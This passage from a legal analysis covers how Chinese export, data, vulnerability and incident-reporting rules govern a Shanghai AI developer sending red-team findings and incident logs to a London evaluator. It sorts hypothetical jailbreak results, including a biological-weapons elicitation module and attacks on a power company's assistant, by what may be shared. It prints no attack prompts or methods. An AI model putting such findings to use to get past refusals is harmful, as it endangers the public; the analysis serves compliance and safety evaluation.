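Exporters already have to register before exporting the listed technologies, and must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases where a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or controller. The commerce ministry can add other cases. Licensing the evaluator to run a listed attack tool in London would require registration. Emailing a report of what the tool found does not obviously fit any of these cases, unless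 the report explains how to rebuild the tool.

The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry also said that offering a restricted model to foreign users through an app or online connection would not count as exporting its technology. The evaluator could therefore attack the model from London without the developer needing a technology licence for that access, but the data and vulnerability rules would still apply to the findings.

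### Biological and other weapons findings

Unlike factor h, factor n can apply to a biological finding that is already public or does not concern a key target. The threshold for harm is also low, because the standard's national security considerations include data that could lead to a serious epidemic or a major biosafety risk.

Red teams may count an attack as successful when the model stops refusing, even if its answer is wrong or no more detailed than a school textbook. Any expert notes on the answers need the same protection as the transcript, because a note correcting the model's mistakes could be more useful than the answer.

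The 2021 rules fit these findings poorly because they cover flaws in network products. A laboratory method is not such a flaw, although the prompt that extracted it might be. Publishing the findings would not solve the problem either, because releasing usable instructions would cause the harm that the grading rules are meant to prevent. The October draft adds pathogen-related technology, so a detailed finding could also raise export control questions.

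Annex G treats other weapons less directly. Factor k covers data that someone could use for nuclear sabotage, such as power station designs. No separate factor covers chemical weapons, but a usable answer about them could still match factor o, which covers threats to public safety and life, or one of the two catch-all factors at the end of the annex.

### A report of 300 attacks

Suppose the Shanghai developer's red team records 300 successful attacks and the London evaluator asks for the full report. The report contains no personal information. One attack exploits an unpatched flaw in serving software that many other companies also use. This software runs a model and passes users' requests to it. A separate module tests whether the model helps with biological weapons.

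| Part of the report | Attacks | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Published techniques that the developer has since blocked | 220 | Send them now, after checking the answers |
| Unpublished prompts that still produce prohibited text | 55 | Fix them first |
| Attacks on a power company's maintenance assistant | 12 | Keep them in China unless the authorities clear them |
| Flaw in the serving software | 1 | Wait for a fix and publication |
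| Biological module | 12 | Keep any usable answers in China unless the CAC approves their export |

The developer can also immediately send a summary of all 300, with the number of attacks in each group and how often they worked. The summary should not name the power company or the serving software. Even identifying the faulty part of the software could reveal vulnerability information, because an attacker would then know where to look.

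The 220 blocked attacks are the easiest to release because they no longer work on the model and the techniques are already public. The developer still has to check the model's answers, since an old technique can produce a dangerous new answer, and confirm that the prompts do not work on its other models.

The 55 working prompts are probably general data if they produce only insults, fake reviews and similar text. The developer can also argue that the 2021 ban does not apply, both because the prompts do not break into anything and because they concern its own product. It could therefore defend sending them now, but waiting for a fix has few drawbacks and makes a leak much less harmful.

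Any of the 55 that produce political text need a separate check. Linklaters found that a leaked draft of Annex G included data affecting political security, which the final version dropped. The firm guessed that the drafters had moved this data to a stricter category, so its absence from the annex does not mean it is safe to export.

The 12 attacks on the power company's assistant match factor h if they give an attacker a way into the company's systems. The developer needs the company's consent to share them. It should also ask the authorities whether they consider the findings important data, and apply for a security assessment if they do. The developer cannot publish the findings instead, because the 2021 rules prohibit finders from publishing details of flaws in systems that an operator is using. Once the power company has fixed the assistant, the developer can ask the authorities again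 with a stronger case.

The flaw in the serving software has the tightest deadline. If the software is part of a product the developer sells, and the red team confirms the flaw on 1 March, the developer must report it to MIIT by 3 March. It must also notify the software's maker, and according to the Chinese table it must do so immediately. If the developer only runs the software on its own servers, it is a network operator, which must fix its own systems but is only encouraged to report the flaw. An online model service falls between these cases, so reporting within two days is safer.

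The product's maintainers may be volunteers in several countries. The exception for the product's provider should let the developer tell them about the flaw wherever they live, but the developer should use a private channel that only the maintainers can read. Posting to a mailing list that includes engineers from other foreign companies would go beyond the exception. The developer has to wait until the flaw is public before telling the evaluator. If the maintainers release a fix on 20 March and publish an explanation on 27 March, the developer should send the evaluator its account on or after 27 March and leave out any details that the explanation does not reveal.

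If a future AI catalogue listed undisclosed flaws in serving software as important data, the developer would have to notify foreign maintainers immediately under the 2021 rules but wait for the CAC's approval under the export rules. An exemption like the one in the car guidelines for fixing reported vulnerabilities would avoid this conflict.

An expert should read all 12 biological transcripts before any leave China. If nine contain only errors or general textbook knowledge, the developer can send those nine to London without the prompts, which might extract something worse on another attempt. For the other three, the developer can report that the attacks succeeded and how the expert rated them, but it should not rely on Article 2 to send the answers themselves. If the evaluator has to verify the ratings, a second expert in China could read the three transcripts and send London only a conclusion.

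## Incident logs and incident reports

An incident log usually contains personal information, so exporting it can require approval whether or not it is important data. The log is one of several records of an incident, and the Shanghai developer may be free to export some but not others.

Suppose the power company's maintenance assistant misreads a network diagram and tells an engineer to open the wrong switch. A substation shuts down, and 120,000 people lose power for 40 minutes. The event produces four records. No authority has ruled on records like these, so the last column is a prediction.

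| Record | Contents | Can it go to the London evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The conversation, the engineer's name and part of the network diagram | Not unless the authorities clear it |
| Developer's analysis | Why the model misread the diagram, and the repair | Yes, after the developer has fixed the fault and removed details of the grid |
| Report to the authorities | The network's layout, the cause and any known weaknesses | Not as filed |
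| Yearly statistics | The number of incidents of each type | Usually |

The developer also needs the power company's consent to share the log or the analysis.

### Counting the people in the log

The thresholds for personal information apply to the total number of people whose data the developer has sent abroad since 1 January. In Hao's translation of the 2024 Provisions, the two that matter most for a log are 10,000 people with sensitive information, where the security assessment starts, and 100,000 people, below which a log without sensitive information needs no procedure.

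Suppose the developer also runs a health chatbot, and its incident log covers 30,000 users, of whom 12,000 described an illness. The procedure depends on how much the developer removes:

| Version of the log | People with sensitive information | Other people | Procedure for personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12,000 | 18,000 | Security assessment |
| 3,000 of the medical entries deleted | 9,000 | 18,000 | Standard contract or certification |
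| All sensitive details deleted | 0 | 30,000 | None |
| Properly anonymised | 0 | 0 | None |

The table applies to a developer that does not operate critical infrastructure, has exported no other personal information this year and cannot use an exemption, such as the one for emergencies. It uses the national thresholds, not Beijing's higher ones for training data. If the developer had sent the complaints of 1,500 other patients to a foreign insurer in February, exporting the second version would bring the total to 10,500 patients and require an assessment.

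Lawyers disagree about whether exempt exports count towards the total. Suppose the 1,500 people were employees whose bank details the developer had sent to a payroll office in Singapore under the exemption for staff management. The CAC's answers on the 2024 Provisions exclude such exports, so the total would stay at 9,000. Liu argues that they should count, because a large collection of personal data can threaten national security whatever the reason for exporting it. This criticism of the rule is reasonable, but the CAC runs the assessments, so the developer can probably rely on the CAC's view.

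Who exports the data can matter more than how many people it covers. If the power company is the data handler for its assistant's conversations, it would normally have to arrange the export. As an operator of critical infrastructure, it would need an assessment to export even one engineer's name, unless an exemption applied.

When none of the three procedures applies, Article 10 of the 2024 Provisions still obliges the developer to notify people, obtain their consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on their privacy. In the version with 30,000 users and no sensitive details, the developer might have to write to every user for permission to show their complaints to a foreign evaluator, and many would not reply.

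Anonymising the log avoids this, but it takes more than deleting account numbers. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person from it and nobody can reverse the process. A user may have typed "I'm the only dentist in the village", which could identify them without an account number. If the developer replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the log still contains personal information. The developer would need to rewrite or remove many of the conversations, and a short description of each incident may serve the evaluator just as well.

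### When personal information becomes important data

A log that needs an assessment because it covers 12,000 patients is not important data for that reason alone. Liu argues that neither assessment threshold (1 million people, or 10,000 if the information is sensitive) should define important data, because a head count does not show how dangerous the information is.

A small log could be more dangerous than a large one. Liu's example is medical or financial information about people in sensitive posts, such as soldiers, which someone could use to threaten or bribe them. A log of 40 conversations in which officers at a naval base discuss their debts might therefore endanger national security, while 12,000 complaints about bad advice on colds would not. Liu recommends volume thresholds for data in sensitive fields but none for data about sensitive people or places, the same approach as a US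 order of February 2024.

Combining harmless entries can also reveal secrets. Liu cites the fitness app Strava, whose published map of users' movements let researchers locate American military bases in Afghanistan. An incident log with times and locations could do the same on a smaller scale, even if the developer had removed every name. Deleting exact locations would usually prevent this without making the log less useful to a safety evaluator.

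### Power companies, ministries and public feeling

A record of an incident at a critical infrastructure operator is not automatically important data. If the power company's holiday-booking chatbot gives an employee the wrong dates, the log contains nothing about the grid. The blackout log, by contrast, contains part of a network layout, which factor g of Annex G lists and an attacker could use. Beijing already lists cockpit recordings from a single air accident, so a future AI catalogue could cover the log of a single blackout.

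The developer's analysis can avoid most of these problems. A finding such as "the model confused two symbols" describes the model and does not reveal where the substation is. But if anyone who can edit a diagram could cause the same mistake, the analysis also describes an undisclosed way to attack a power company, which fits factor h. The developer should therefore repair the fault before sending the analysis, and check that other customers' assistants do not have the same fault.

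The column of customer names may be enough to make a log sensitive if it includes government or defence customers, because factor h covers lists of such customers. If the log shows that a defence manufacturer uses the developer's assistant, an attacker learns that breaking into the developer might be a way to reach the manufacturer. Replacing customers' names with codes helps, unless the conversations reveal what kind of customer is involved, as a question about repairing a missile launcher would.

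Incidents that could upset the public come under factor o. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells 8,000 people that a local bank has run out of money, and queues form outside the bank's branches. If the log leaked that afternoon, it could make the panic worse. A leak six months later, when people know the bank is sound, would probably do little harm, so the developer can reduce the risk by waiting to export the log.

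Political incidents are harder to judge because the lower threshold for national security applies. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen described political rumours spread with generative AI as a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. An official who shared this view might treat a log of such rumours as important data.

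The minister's magazine article shows concern about AI risks in general, but it is not a legal rule and does not amount to a public announcement that incident logs are important data. The minister was also describing hostile people who use AI to spread rumours, while the developer wants to tell an evaluator how its model failed. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports similar concern at the CAC, where an official listed five AI risks that month, including an extreme loss of control. If the authorities draw up an AI catalogue, incidents of that kind seem more likely to be in it than ordinary wrong answers.

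### Unpublished statistics

Like a single benchmark score, a table of one developer's 412 incidents last year is a poor match for factor o's example of unpublished statistics. A national table of AI failures by industry, compiled from reports to the authorities, would be a much better match. If an official gave the developer an advance copy of that table, the developer should not send it to London before publication.

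A company's own table can cover nearly as much as a national one, for example if the company supplies most of China's power companies and counts failures by province. The company could then export a national total without the provincial breakdown.

Small groups can identify individual incidents, as they can identify individual results in test scores. Anyone who follows the news can tell which blackout a row labelled "power grid, Jiangsu, March: 1" refers to, and can then learn the cause and the model involved from the columns beside it. If that row were combined with others under "infrastructure, full year: 14", the evaluator could still see how often serious failures occur.

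### What the developer must report at home

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have been in force since 1 November 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), they create no new substantive obligations, because the three data laws and related regulations already imposed a duty to report. The measures add deadlines, required report contents and four severity levels. Companies must report only incidents that are "relatively significant" or worse, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*.

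JETRO's February 2026 report sets out the thresholds, including these:

| Harm | Relatively significant | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a critical infrastructure system stops | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Its main functions stop | 2 hours | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Personal information leaks | 1 million people | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million | 100 million |

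Another threshold in Zhong Lun's list is the loss of electricity or another essential service to more than 100,000 people. The blackout exceeded this threshold because 120,000 people lost power.

JETRO expects few Japanese companies in China to reach the thresholds, because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information. That reasoning does not apply to the owner of a popular chatbot, because one leak could expose a million users' conversations.

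An ordinary company has four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace office. When critical infrastructure is involved, the operator has one hour to tell the police and the department that oversees its industry. The power company depends on the developer for information about the model. Under Article 5 of the measures, it must have a contract requiring its service providers to tell it about incidents and help with the report. The developer may also have to file its own report if the assistant runs on its servers, since the measures cover anyone who provides services through a network in China.

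The first report can be short if the cause is still unknown. It must identify the organisation and system, and describe what happened, the harm and the response. The sources give different deadlines for adding the remaining details. China Law Library's English translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives 24 hours. JETRO gives 72 hours, as does its copy of the official form, while Zhong Lun says only that the company must add the details in a timely manner. Adding them within 24 hours would satisfy all three.

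The developer then files a full report within 30 days of ending its response, covering the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has changed. Much of the report will repeat the developer's own analysis. A sector regulator may also require a separate report. MIIT, for example, has its own emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and telecoms.

### Which AI failures count as cybersecurity incidents?

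The measures do not mention AI, but they cover more than hacking. According to the CAC's answers to the press, an incident can result from human causes, attacks, software defects or other factors. It must harm a network or information system, or its data or business applications, and also negatively affect the country, society or the economy.

The blackout fits this definition if the wrong instruction disrupted the power company's control systems, even though there was no attack. An AI agent deleting a hospital's appointment records would fit too, but the hospital would have to report it only if the harm reached one of the thresholds.

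An incident in which a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice probably falls outside the measures, because the advice harms a person but leaves the network, the data and the application intact. The developer could be asked to treat the wrong answer itself as damage to a "business application", but then every chatbot mistake would meet part of the definition, and the word "harm" would exclude very little.

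Harmful content has its own reporting threshold, which can be as low as 10,000 views, but in JETRO's table it applies when someone has attacked or tampered with a website or platform. If an intruder makes the chatbot publish a banned slogan on the developer's home page, the developer may have to report it within four hours. The threshold does not clearly apply if the chatbot produces the slogan without any intrusion, even if a user's screenshot of it gets a million views. A jailbreak is an intermediate case, because the user manipulates the model without breaking into the platform.

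In September 2025, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a separate guide for generative AI that covers a wider range of incidents. It divides them into 10 categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) says the categories follow the national standard on classifying cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023. The CAC based its severity levels on the same standard, which supports the argument that a serious content failure is a cybersecurity incident.

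The official form suggests otherwise. JETRO's copy has boxes for malicious programs, attacks, data security, equipment faults and several other types of incident, but none for content. A developer reporting a harmful answer would probably have to tick "other". The TC260 guide is also voluntary, although it recommends reporting more serious incidents immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). If a content failure attracts wide attention, the developer would do well to call the CAC's hotline, 12387, to ask whether to report it. The measures allow heavier penalties when late or missing reports lead to serious harm, and lighter ones for companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

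### What the developer may tell foreigners after filing

Filing a report does not by itself stop the developer from discussing the incident with people abroad. None of the 14 articles in China Law Library's translation prohibits such discussion. Other laws require some disclosure. According to JETRO, the Data Security Law requires companies to tell users about data security incidents, and some of the developer's users may live abroad. When personal information has leaked, the notice must explain what leaked, the cause, the possible harm, and what the company and the user can do about it.

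The filed report is a poor document to send abroad. The official form has one field for the layout of the affected network and another for possible attackers, routes of attack and existing weaknesses. A completed form about the blackout could therefore match factors g and h more closely than the raw log. If the report describes an unpublished flaw, the 2021 vulnerability rules may also restrict who can receive it.

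The developer should also choose carefully how it justifies the severity level. On the form, it gives the relevant clause of the grading guidelines, and one clause covers the theft of core or important data. A developer that cited this clause would struggle to argue later that the same data were general data, and might prompt the authorities to designate them as important. If the incident also meets the threshold for personal information or economic loss, the developer can cite that instead, provided it does not conceal what was stolen.

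A report could also become a state secret, though this is unlikely for an ordinary AI failure. Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, something is a state secret only if the authorities have classified it through a legal procedure. The 2025 rules on classifying secrets give that power to state bodies and to organisations that handle state secrets, and require them to classify as little as possible. Officials do not classify a report merely by receiving it. But classification applies to matters rather than documents, so if officials classified the cause of the blackout, the developer could not avoid the restriction by describing it in a new file.

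The authorities have reasons not to make reporting too risky for companies. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says that China's regulation of the most advanced AI depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. Developers might report less if reporting a failure meant they could no longer discuss it with foreign customers and researchers. China also works with other countries on how to handle AI incidents. In August 2026, MIIT and other Chinese bodies submitted a draft, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. The draft concerns methods, so it is not a precedent for sending the records of a particular incident abroad.

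The developer should write a separate account of the blackout for the London evaluator. It could explain that an assistant at an infrastructure company misread a diagram, that more than 100,000 people lost a service for less than an hour, and that the developer has since added a check by a second engineer. The power company should approve the text. If the authorities are still investigating, the developer should also ask whether they object.

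The separate ban on giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement bodies without approval still applies. Liu stresses that the exemptions in the 2024 Provisions do not lift this ban for personal information.
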